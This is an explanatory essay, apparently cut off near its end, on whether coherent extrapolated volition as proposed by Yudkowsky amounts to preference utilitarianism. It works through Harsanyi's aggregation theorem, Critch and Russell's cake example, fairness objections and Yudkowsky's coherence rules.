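# Whether extrapolated and aggregated human values amount to preference utilitarianism, and what that would mean for designing a friendly AI

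## What do "coherent extrapolated volition" and "preference utilitarianism" mean?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI risk researcher, published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roughly, the AI should work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought longer and were closer to the people they wish to be, and act where those improved wishes largely agree. Preference utilitarianism, an older theory in moral philosophy, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction of people's preferences, counting each person's equally.

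Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and preference utilitarianism both start from what people want, and both need a way to turn billions of wants into one decision. CEV may therefore be just preference utilitarianism applied by a very powerful computer. If so, the standard objections to utilitarianism also apply to CEV, and a designer might ask why the moral theory shouldn't be written into the AI from the start. Whether the two are the same depends on the details of both ideas, beginning with what "want" means.

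### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". To extrapolate a volition is to work out what a person would choose under better conditions than the actual ones.

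The diamond example requires so little extrapolation that it is easy to miss. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred comes from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. By "friendly" he means that the AI's goals are good for humanity. Fred would need years of education to answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. CEV requires that much extrapolation for everybody.

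Yudkowsky names four ways in which the AI should improve on people as they are:

- **Knew more.** This covers the diamond.
- **Thought faster.** Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, the same person would see a simpler method and prefer it.
- **Were more the people we wished we were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
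- **Had grown up farther together.** People change one another's minds, so the AI should not model each of them as if they did their thinking alone in a padded cell.

"Coherent" means that the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, which may not be all of them, according to a clarification from Yudkowsky on the reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* at the online forum LessWrong. In a later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example of people who all want not to end up as paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from ending up as paperclips, but it shouldn't intervene over the toppings. The LessWrong page also notes that people often use "CEV" for what a single idealised person would want. That looser use leaves out the hard part, which is combining different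 people's wishes.

### What utilitarians add up

Jeremy Bentham's original utilitarianism, which philosophers call hedonistic, counts happiness and suffering. Preference utilitarianism counts whether the things people want actually happen. The two usually agree, because people mostly want what they expect to enjoy. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik 2006) lists some cases where they differ, such as a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, or a person who refuses to enter an "experience machine" that would supply nothing but bliss. The refusal looks like a mistake to a hedonistic utilitarian, but a preference utilitarian would treat it as decisive, at least if the person understands the offer.

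In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi defends the preference side. He argues that people want real success and real love, and would not accept an illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference. And when parents make sacrifices for a child, they mainly want the child's happiness, not their own satisfaction. A theory that traces every motive to one's own pleasure can't easily explain this.

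Yudkowsky gives four explanations of what is wrong with giving Fred box A. One is that Fred would have been happier with box B, and the other three concern what he wanted, what he would have chosen with the right information and what he would later wish he had chosen. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian would both give him box B, so his case doesn't decide between the two views. But Yudkowsky defines CEV in terms of wishes, and if humanity still refused the experience machine after extrapolation, the AI would have no reason to build one. So if CEV is a kind of utilitarianism, it is preference utilitarianism.

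To show how preference utilitarianism settles a conflict, Tomasik imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about stopping him. If Dorothy's preference is twice as strong, it gets twice the weight, so Chris doesn't get to build the towers. The arithmetic is trivial once "twice as strong" is defined, but defining it takes some technical work.

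### Utility functions

Economists measure the strength of a preference by looking at gambles. Suppose Fred likes a diamond best, a silver ring next and an empty box least. Give the diamond the number 1 and the empty box the number 0. Now offer him either the ring for certain or a sealed box that might contain the diamond and is otherwise empty. If Fred can't decide when the chance of a diamond is 70 per cent, the ring gets the number 0.7, because that is what the gamble is worth on average:

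0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

He would give up the ring for the sealed box at a 90 per cent chance, but would keep it at 50 per cent. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose ranking of gambles meets four consistency conditions has such a function.

Real people often fail to meet the conditions. Yudkowsky describes somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and he says that experiments in behavioural economics have found such circular preferences many times. No set of numbers can represent them. He had already conceded in his 2004 essay that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so anyone who describes extrapolated people this way is either assuming that extrapolation has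 made their preferences consistent or accepting that the description doesn't fit them exactly.

The scale is also arbitrary. Multiply all Fred's numbers by ten and add five, and the diamond gets 15, the ring 12 and the empty box 5. Every choice he makes stays the same. The numbers show how Fred's wants compare with each other, and nothing about how they compare with Dorothy's. A preference utilitarian who writes *u*₁(*x*) for the first person's utility from an outcome *x*, *u*₂(*x*) for the second person's and so on wants the outcome with the largest total

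*W*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)

and that total means something only if everyone's numbers are on a common scale. Gambles alone do not supply one.

In terms of utility functions, some of Yudkowsky's idealisations change only a person's probabilities, while others change the utilities themselves. Say Fred thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the diamond is in box A. If he values the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, box A is worth 0.6 to him and box B 0.4. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, box A is worth 0 and box B is worth 1, but he values diamonds and empty boxes the same as before. Removing Fred's hatred of Steve does change his utilities, because he would no longer want Steve dead. Correcting someone's probabilities is fairly uncontroversial, but changing what they value is a much bigger intervention, even if they would approve of the change.

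### Utilitarians idealise too

Well before 2004, leading preference utilitarians had stopped using people's actual preferences, errors and all, as their standard. So CEV's focus on what people would want if they were better informed doesn't distinguish it from preference utilitarianism.

Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in behaviour and speech, from informed preferences, which the person would have with all the relevant information and after making full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Drug A would cure him and drug B would do nothing, so his informed preference is for drug A. The example is similar to that of Fred and the diamond. Harsanyi holds that ethics should define utility by informed preferences, and he traces this view to papers he published in 1958 and 1977.

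Another of his formulations, quoted by Egonsson (2006, in Swedish), is stricter. It defines a person's "true" preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Egonsson adds that most moral theories that give weight to preferences require some idealisation of this sort. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who also worked with informed desires, pointed out that desires change over time, which makes it unclear whether to measure the satisfaction of the younger self or the older one. Harsanyi replied that only the preferences, actual or informed, that a person has at present should count. Tomasik describes the idealised preferences in most versions of the theory as what someone would want with more knowledge, more wisdom, a better capacity for reflection and more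 experience, which is very close to Yudkowsky's description.

The match is imperfect. "Knew more" and "thought faster" correspond closely to Harsanyi's full information and careful reasoning. "Were more the people we wished we were" has a partial counterpart in his treatment of addiction, where an addict who decides on reflection to quit and seeks medical help really does prefer to quit, even if he reaches for the drug that evening. "Had grown up farther together" has no obvious counterpart, because a person's informed preference is what that person would want with better facts, however other people develop. Still, a preference utilitarian could adopt this fourth idealisation and remain a preference utilitarian. Extrapolation therefore doesn't distinguish the two ideas, and any difference has to lie in how the AI combines the preferences.

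*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him further, to happiness. Suppose Ann wants Bob to do well purely for his own sake. A sum of preferences then counts Bob's welfare twice, once through his preferences and once through Ann's, and it counts the welfare of popular people many times. Tomasik also worries about double counting, but he thinks the problem is smaller in practice because much of most people's concern is for themselves. If this criticism is right and CEV adds up preferences, it applies to CEV too.

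### Two claims in one

"CEV amounts to preference utilitarianism" can mean two things. The procedure claim is that CEV combines extrapolated preferences by maximising their sum, or by an equivalent rule. The endorsement claim is that humans, once extrapolated, would accept preference utilitarianism.

The AI's method can be utilitarian even if the people it consults are not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the AI adds up everyone's extrapolated preferences, and that after learning and reflection everyone is still convinced that promises must be kept, even when breaking one would satisfy more preferences overall. The AI counts that conviction along with their other preferences. If the conviction is strong enough, the AI will bring about a world where people scrupulously keep their promises.

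Now suppose instead that the AI never adds up people's preferences and acts only when nine in ten extrapolated people agree. It finds that all of them have become preference utilitarians and want a machine that maximises the sum. Because they agree, the AI would turn itself into that machine. CEV allows this because Yudkowsky describes it as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that may replace itself with whatever procedure people would prefer.

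The evidence for the two claims is different as well. Harsanyi's theorem that a social ranking must, under certain conditions, be a weighted sum of individual utilities bears on the procedure claim, but not on what anybody would come to believe. Yudkowsky doubted something close to the endorsement claim. He wrote that if some moral argument were so compelling that every open-minded human had to accept it, CEV would find it, but he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand unifying theory to find.

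### A plan and a theory

Even if both claims were true, CEV and preference utilitarianism would still be different kinds of thing, because utilitarianism is a theory of what makes acts right, while Yudkowsky offered CEV as a plan for what to build. When asked whether he proposed it because his own moral philosophy told him to want whatever everyone else wants, he said no. He values other people getting what they want, among many other things, but he would refuse to help with some wishes however many people shared them. He described CEV as his attempt "not to be a jerk" to the rest of humanity. He also wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. A convinced preference utilitarian can't say that about the greatest total satisfaction of preferences.

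In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky says that the best he can do with a moral question is to take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". He later restated this as an explicit theory of what "right" means, separate from CEV, which he presents as a plan for what to do with an extremely advanced AI and as too difficult for anyone's first attempt. The theory's standard is what an idealised version of *oneself* would want. It doesn't sum over other people's preferences, so it isn't preference utilitarianism either, unless one's idealised self happens to be a preference utilitarian.

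The remaining question is whether an AI running CEV would choose the acts that preference utilitarianism ranks highest. Hardly anyone seems to have argued at length that it would. Some commenters on LessWrong have simply asserted that CEV is a form of utilitarianism, and other readers have rejected the claim. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, an encyclopedia entry on the wiki krisyotam.com, comes close to making the same claim when it describes CEV as aggregating human preferences into "a coherent utility function", but a utility function for a whole population need not be a sum of individual utilities. A function that copied one person's utilities and ignored everyone else's would also be coherent.

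Tomasik comes closest to addressing the question from the utilitarian side, and he resists equating CEV with preference utilitarianism. In *CEV: a utilitarian critique*, posted in 2013, he discusses why utilitarians can't simply trust CEV to discover that the suffering of wild animals matters and act accordingly. He later warmed to CEV as a compromise among people with different values, but remained apprehensive about the conclusions it might reach. His view is weaker evidence that the two differ than it seems, because his worry is largely about suffering, much of it in beings that aren't human, and a preference utilitarianism that counted only human preferences would worry him for the same reason.

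## Must any sensible way of combining people's preferences be a weighted sum?

The best argument for the procedure claim is a theorem Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Earlier utilitarians had argued about what to add up, but even Mill and Sidgwick took the adding for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025). Harsanyi derived addition from premises that don't mention it. Applied to CEV, his argument is that an AI can be consistent and respect everyone's extrapolated preferences only if it maximises a weighted sum of them.

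### Harsanyi's premises

Harsanyi starts from gambles, because people rarely know exactly what will come of a choice. He assumes that each person's preferences between gambles meet the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive a utility function:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers a diamond to a ring and a ring to an empty box also prefers the diamond to the empty box.
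- Continuity: that same person would give up the ring for a high enough chance of the diamond, and would keep it if the chance were low enough.
- Independence: if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of some third prize into both doesn't change the preference.

He assumes that the group's ranking of gambles also meets these conditions. For CEV, the group's ranking is whatever ranking the AI acts on.

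The Pareto condition then connects the group's preferences to those of its members. If everyone is indifferent between gambles X and Y, the group must be too. If somebody prefers X and nobody prefers Y, the group must prefer X.

It follows that there are positive weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ for which the group always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of

*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

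A preference utilitarian also wants the weights to be equal once everyone's utilities are on a common scale. In 1955 Harsanyi used only the indifference part of the Pareto condition, which allows negative weights. A negative weight would make a person's satisfaction count against an option, and Harsanyi noted that ruling such weights out takes a further postulate.

### The coin toss

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, applies the theorem to a friendly AI. Its author argues that an AI which combines preferences in any other way may make a choice that is worse for every single person, so people who dislike adding utilities had "better learn to like it". A small example shows how such a choice comes about. Alice and Bob have these utilities:

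| Option | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Somebody gets nothing under A or B, so a group that looks after its worst-off member would rank C above both. The coin toss's expected utility to the group is ½*W*(A) + ½*W*(B). Both *W*(A) and *W*(B) are lower than *W*(C), so their average is too, and the group must rank C above the toss. But Alice and Bob would each rather have the toss, because it gives them 0.5 on average and C gives them only 0.4. An AI with this ranking would give them C even though both of them want the toss.

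A weighted sum never leads to this. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is *v*, then A scores *w*, B scores *v* and C scores 0.4(*w* + *v*). The larger of *w* and *v* is at least half of *w* + *v*, so A or B always beats C. Weighted sums can still favour a compromise. If C gave Alice and Bob 0.6 each, equal weights would rank it first, and both would prefer it to the toss.

The group could try to avoid the problem by ranking the toss above C, and C above both A and B. Many people find that ranking reasonable because the toss gives each person a fair chance. But it violates expected utility theory, because the toss can only result in A or B, and the group ranks both below C.

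### Why the utilities add up

The coin toss example rules out only one ranking, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the general result with very little mathematics. Suppose Alice and Bob are each about to get a piece of fruit and care only about their own. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Alice's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. *W*(apple, strawberry) is the group's utility when Alice gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and *W*(coconut, coconut) is set to 0.

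Now compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the "together" gamble, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the "separate" gamble, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Alice has a 50 per cent chance of an apple in both gambles, and Bob has a 50 per cent chance of a strawberry in both. Neither of them cares which gamble they get, so by the Pareto condition the group doesn't care either:

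½*W*(apple, strawberry) + ½*W*(coconut, coconut) = ½*W*(apple, coconut) + ½*W*(coconut, strawberry)

Since *W*(coconut, coconut) is 0, doubling both sides leaves

*W*(apple, strawberry) = *W*(apple, coconut) + *W*(coconut, strawberry)

The addition arises because the group's utility splits into a part that depends on Alice's fruit and a part that depends on Bob's.

It remains to connect Alice's part to her own utility. By the definition of *a*, she is indifferent between a certain apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, he is indifferent too. So the group must be indifferent, which means that

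*W*(apple, coconut) = *a* × *W*(banana, coconut)

Call *W*(banana, coconut) Alice's weight, *w*. The same reasoning gives Bob a weight *v*, and the group's utility for the apple and the strawberry is *wa* + *vs*.

An egalitarian should object to the comparison of the two gambles, because in "together" Alice and Bob either both get fruit they like or both get coconuts, while in "separate" one of them always does worse than the other. A group that minds inequality might therefore prefer "together". But neither Alice nor Bob cares about inequality in this example, so the group would be acting on a concern none of its members has. If they did care, their utilities would depend on each other's fruit, and the sum would already include that concern.

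The proof also requires that Alice can get any fruit, whatever Bob gets. Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption that he didn't state until 1992, nine years after the philosopher Michael Resnik had pointed it out. When people have preferences about the whole world, the assumption often fails. Chris wants domino towers and Dorothy wants there to be none, so no outcome satisfies both. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking. Whatever satisfies Chris frustrates Dorothy to the same degree on her own scale, so weights of 3 for him and 2 for her produce the same ranking as weights of 2 and 1. Because the two never prefer the same outcome, any ranking based only on how many towers Chris gets to build satisfies the Pareto condition, even one that always matches Dorothy's preferences.

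### What extrapolation adds

Real people don't meet Harsanyi's conditions. Yudkowsky's pizza eater, for example, has circular preferences. This person would pay a penny to swap a mushroom pizza for pineapple, another penny to swap that for onion, and a third to get the mushroom pizza back. Such arguments, which philosophers call money pumps, are among the main reasons for thinking that people would remove these inconsistencies on reflection. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, cites them as a reason to expect CEV-like idealised values to be coherent, but later admits to not being fully convinced.

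Harsanyi had already allowed for this in 1955. In one footnote he suggested that readers worried about people's irrationality could apply his postulates to people's idealised "true" preferences. In another he proposed the same remedy for people whose choices between gambles break the rules because they enjoy danger. So he had an early version of extrapolation in mind, and CEV would supply the kind of input he wanted.

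Extrapolation may not leave each person with a single coherent set of preferences. Completeness looks the most doubtful of the four conditions. Somebody might think for a thousand years about whether to be a parent or a monk and still be unable to rank the two lives. Harsanyi's original theorem doesn't apply directly to preferences with such gaps. Economists have studied how to combine them, most recently in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), by giving each person a set of utility functions instead of one.

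*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group which violates the Pareto condition only slightly still ends up close to a weighted sum. This seems to answer, for that condition at least, a warning Qiaochu Yuan gives in the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post about a different theorem. Yuan recommends Harsanyi's theorem as more relevant but warns against taking any theorem too seriously, because relaxing the assumptions even slightly can make the whole result fail. The 2025 proof assumes expected utility throughout, so it doesn't address the warning for people or groups that violate that assumption.

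### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same odds for each gamble. Alice and Bob agree that the coin is fair, but they may disagree about whether a treaty will hold or a drug will work. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell show that the theorem fails for people with different beliefs, and they derive a replacement.

Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Halving the cake gives each of them 20. Now suppose that the robot promises to give Alice the whole cake if it's red and Bob the whole cake if it's green. Each expects

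0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

so both prefer this plan to halving.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − *r*), and halving it scores 20, whatever the colour. Bob gets the cake if *r* is below one third, and Alice gets it if *r* is above two thirds. In between, the robot cuts the cake in half. Two options tie when *r* is exactly one third or two thirds, but Critch and Russell check that no way of breaking the tie does as well for both people as the bet.

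Their theorem describes how a robot must act if no other plan could make one person better off without making another worse off. The robot must judge how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person had given to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so their weights are now in the ratio nine to one. Giving Alice the cake scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

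Alice and Bob have in effect made a bet, and the winner gets more influence over the robot. If the same thing happened three times in a row, with independent predictions, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's. An AI that served today's humanity this way might end up working mostly for the people who happened to forecast well, which is hard to reconcile with counting everyone's preferences equally.

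Extrapolation may remove the problem. When people share the same beliefs, they always assign the same probabilities, so the weights never change and Critch and Russell get Harsanyi's result back. The LessWrong post on CEV argues that the AI's probability estimates would be better than anyone's, and that the Pareto condition could apply to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI does. This seems right in the case of the cake. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because one of them is wrong about the colour, and an AI that is supposed to correct mistakes has little reason to follow a unanimous wish that depends on one.

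But another commenter replied that it depends on what people's "priors" (their beliefs before looking at the evidence) really are, and on whether everyone has the same ones. Telling people more gives them the same evidence, but people with different priors can still draw different conclusions from it. One look settles the colour of a cake, but there may never be enough evidence to make everyone agree on something like the existence of God. An AI could still get the theorem to apply by substituting its own probabilities for everyone else's, but that goes further than informing people. And the people who have to agree to build the AI would still have their present beliefs, so they may insist on something like the bet.

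### Is it a sum of anything that matters?

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi proved much less than he thought. Sen called Harsanyi's results "representation theorems", meaning that they show how to express a ranking in numbers and have little to do with ethics. John Weymark later developed the criticism. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* quotes a short version of it, according to which Harsanyi "has done nothing to establish any connection" between his utilities and well-being.

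In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Total well-being is 10 whether two people have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has none. But the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome (2.24 + 2.24) and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the group prefers the equal outcome. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when the person who gets it is worse off. It meets all of Harsanyi's conditions but isn't utilitarianism about well-being.

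Even so, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem is important because it links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. With square-root utilities, a person would rather have 5 units for certain than a coin toss between 10 and nothing, and the group is just as averse to unequal well-being. The group can't be more averse to inequality than its members are to risk. To get to utilitarianism, one would have to argue that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being. The philosopher John Broome finds that implausible at first sight, since it would make a double-or-quits bet on one's whole well-being just as good as keeping what one has.

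Broome and Hilary Greaves give a different reply: well-being may not come in definite amounts until someone chooses a way to measure it. A box can be "twice the size" of another in height, surface area or volume, and none of these is the only correct meaning. If well-being is like that, we are free to measure it by people's choices between gambles, and Harsanyi's sum is then a sum of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen more directly. They take as given a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank options by a weighted version of the same sum.

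Sen's objection matters less for the procedure claim than for utilitarianism in general, because preference utilitarians add up satisfied preferences and don't have to connect them with well-being. But some of the problem remains. Fred was indifferent between the ring and a 70 per cent chance of the diamond. He may like the ring 70 per cent as much as the diamond, or he may like it only half as much and strongly dislike risk. His choices between gambles are the same in both cases. A preference utilitarian who defines the strength of a preference by such choices can accept Harsanyi's sum as it stands. One who thinks strength is something Fred feels, separate from his dislike of risk, faces the same objection Sen raised about well-being.

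### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the independence condition. A commenter on the LessWrong post about CEV gives an example of the kind he had in mind. Six people want the same indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die for it seems fairer than handing it to one of them. But under expected utility, a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, so if all six results are equally good, the roll can't be better than any of them. And if one person likes pie slightly more than the others, an AI that adds utilities with equal weights gives that person the slice without rolling.

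One reply is that getting no pie after losing a fair roll is a different result from getting no pie because the AI favours somebody else, and people usually mind the difference. If the six care about fair treatment, their utilities already reflect it, and the sum can favour the roll. This reply suits CEV, which extrapolates people's wishes about how an AI should treat them along with their other wishes. But the reply is risky, because one can defend any ranking against any objection by redescribing the results finely enough.

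Rejecting independence also creates a problem. If Alice wins the die roll, the AI must choose between giving her the pie and rolling again. It has already judged that rolling is better than giving the pie to anyone outright, so unless it takes the earlier roll into account, it will keep rolling forever.

The LessWrong author gives another argument against such fairness rules, using the example of an AI that always tries to raise the lowest expected utility. Option D gives Alice 0 and Bob 4, option E gives them 1 each, and option F gives Alice 4 and Bob 0. A coin toss determines whether the AI chooses between D and E or between E and F. It would pick E in both cases, so Alice and Bob each expect 1. An AI that adds their utilities would pick D in one case and F in the other, so each would expect 2, and both would prefer the adding AI. The first AI could avoid this by choosing its whole plan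 before the toss, but it would then plan to pick D in one case and F in the other, as the adding AI does.

Something similar might work for the pie. The designers could roll the die before they switch the AI on and let the result determine which utility function it gets. Each person would have a fair chance, and the AI would maximise expected utility from then on. One commenter attributes a similar proposal, using a coin, to Yudkowsky, and another complains that it looks like "too much of a hack". It isn't elegant, but it shows that a fair lottery is compatible with an AI that maximises a weighted sum. Diamond's objection still undermines the idea that the weighted sum captures everything the group cares about, because the sum leaves out the group's reason for rolling the die.

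### Which weights?

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Alice's preferences could count a million times as much as Bob's. With a weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option, Bob's weight could even be zero, which would allow a dictatorship. In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author accepts this and agrees that requiring a weighted sum doesn't rule out every bad way of combining preferences.

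Requiring equal weights doesn't help until there is a common scale, because multiplying all Bob's utilities by ten would give his wishes ten times the influence. Harsanyi wrote in a footnote that further postulates could settle the relative weights only to the extent that there is an objective way to compare people's utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about a more general version of the theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do derive equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being leaves an outcome equally good. Applying that principle requires a way to tell when two people are at the same level.

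In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky mentions theorems by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, according to which it is very hard to avoid leaving everyone worse off than they could be "unless you're adding utility functions in some sense". He calls the choice of scaling factor the big issue. He also isn't sure he accepts the theorems morally at face value.

Another reason not to read too much into "some weighted sum" is that people can reach a decision that maximises one without adding anything up. Suppose that Alice and Bob, both now sure that the cake is red, appoint delegates to argue over it, and the delegates agree to halve it. Halving maximises the weighted sum for any *r* between one third and two thirds. Next week, with different people or different wishes, the matching weights might be different. The LessWrong author compares describing the delegates as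 maximising a sum to saying that every calculation which produces a whole number greater than 1 is really a multiplication of primes.

So Harsanyi's theorem supports only a weak version of the procedure claim. If CEV's AI ranks every option consistently and never goes against a unanimous extrapolated wish, it acts, for any given set of people and preferences, as if it were maximising some weighted sum. Preference utilitarianism also requires the weights to be equal on a common scale and settled before the AI looks at who wants what. An AI that declines to act wherever people disagree might not rank every option, and then even the weak version would fail.

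## Does coherent extrapolated volition, as its author described it, add preferences up?

Yudkowsky never published a formula for combining people's extrapolated wishes. In 2004 he listed some rough rules, but he had made them optional by the time he published the essay. In a later account, he proposed that the AI leave disagreements alone where it can and settle the rest with something like a parliament. None of these proposals is a simple sum of preferences, though all of them give some weight to how strongly people feel, as a sum would.

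### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI running CEV first has to judge how reliable its picture of each person's wishes is. Yudkowsky proposes three measures for this, which he calls "ad hoc" and expects to replace:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Perhaps the AI can say only that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If Fred gets a banana he won't want it, and if he doesn't get one he will complain.
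- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and then the answer would look obvious. At a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

Expected utility handles spread, because a 30 per cent chance of Fred wanting the banana multiplies its value by 0.3. Distance is harder to include, because a preference utilitarian who thinks the fully informed Fred is the right judge of what Fred wants has no obvious reason to give the informed Fred's wish less weight when the present Fred couldn't follow the explanation.

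The AI then looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement between many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they care more, whether from stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might be enough to counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent.

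Adding up preferences by strength could produce that result, though a majority vote couldn't. If 60 people want something with a strength of 1 and 10 people oppose it with a strength of 7, the totals are 60 for and 70 against. The example therefore fits preference utilitarianism well, which may be one reason some readers think CEV is a version of it.

However, "counter" seems to mean only that the 60 per cent don't get their way. If the choice is between doing something and doing nothing, this is the same as the minority winning. But suppose the 10 per cent want the AI to do some third thing. Adding up preferences could lead the AI to do it solely because the 10 per cent feel so strongly. Under the coherence rule, the majority's mild objections might counter it in turn, and the AI would do neither what the majority wants nor what the minority wants.

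### Saying yes and saying no

Yudkowsky also makes coherence easier to counter than to create, so equally strong preferences for and against something don't cancel out. The AI needs little agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures, but a lot to steer humanity into one. The difference between these requirements grows with distance, muddle and spread. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

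A sum has no such asymmetry. If the huge value is 1,000 per cheesecake, the expected value is 800, which counts as much for baking a cheesecake as against destroying one.

A utilitarian could still end up with much the same policy. Ruling out a narrow range of futures leaves almost everything else open, so it usually interferes little with other people's plans, while steering into a narrow range overrides nearly all of them. Some losses are also permanent, whereas an AI that holds off on steering can always do it later. The asymmetry might then be a rule of thumb for maximising a sum under uncertainty. But utilitarians drop a rule of thumb when the totals clearly go against it. Yudkowsky doesn't mention totals, and he makes no such exception to requiring more consensus before the AI steers people into a narrow range of futures.

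### The rules become optional

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the status of these rules within two days, and he left the change visible in the published essay. He worried about how the AI would ever replace its own procedure. If every change requires a compromise with the people who object, the programmers' first attempt will be very hard to improve, and the requirement to compromise will be the hardest part to remove.

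He therefore reclassified the rules about coherence and influence as "auxiliary dynamics", meaning arrangements that humanity might later choose to live under. Another auxiliary dynamic is that the AI should set background rules few enough for people to learn, and not optimise every detail of their lives. He thought programmers should leave such arrangements out of the initial dynamic because they are complicated guesses and hard to remove. He allowed that the rules about coherence and influence might still appear in the initial dynamic, as long as they didn't make it too hard to change.

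The initial dynamic still has to find out what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. But people will disagree about this too, and the essay is vague about what happens then. Yudkowsky wants a "sufficiently strong win" to be enough to rewrite the whole procedure. In his replies to readers, he mostly talks about majorities. Giving the wise and kind more weight, an idea he strongly dislikes, would take a majority of extrapolated people. Basic rights would also depend on a majority. He admits that if humanity split into blocs of 80 and 20 per cent, the larger bloc might vote to disenfranchise the smaller one.

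An ordinary vote ignores how much each side cares. If 80 people each gain 1 from disenfranchising the others, and the other 20 each lose 10, the proposal passes even though the total is

80 × 1 − 20 × 10 = −120

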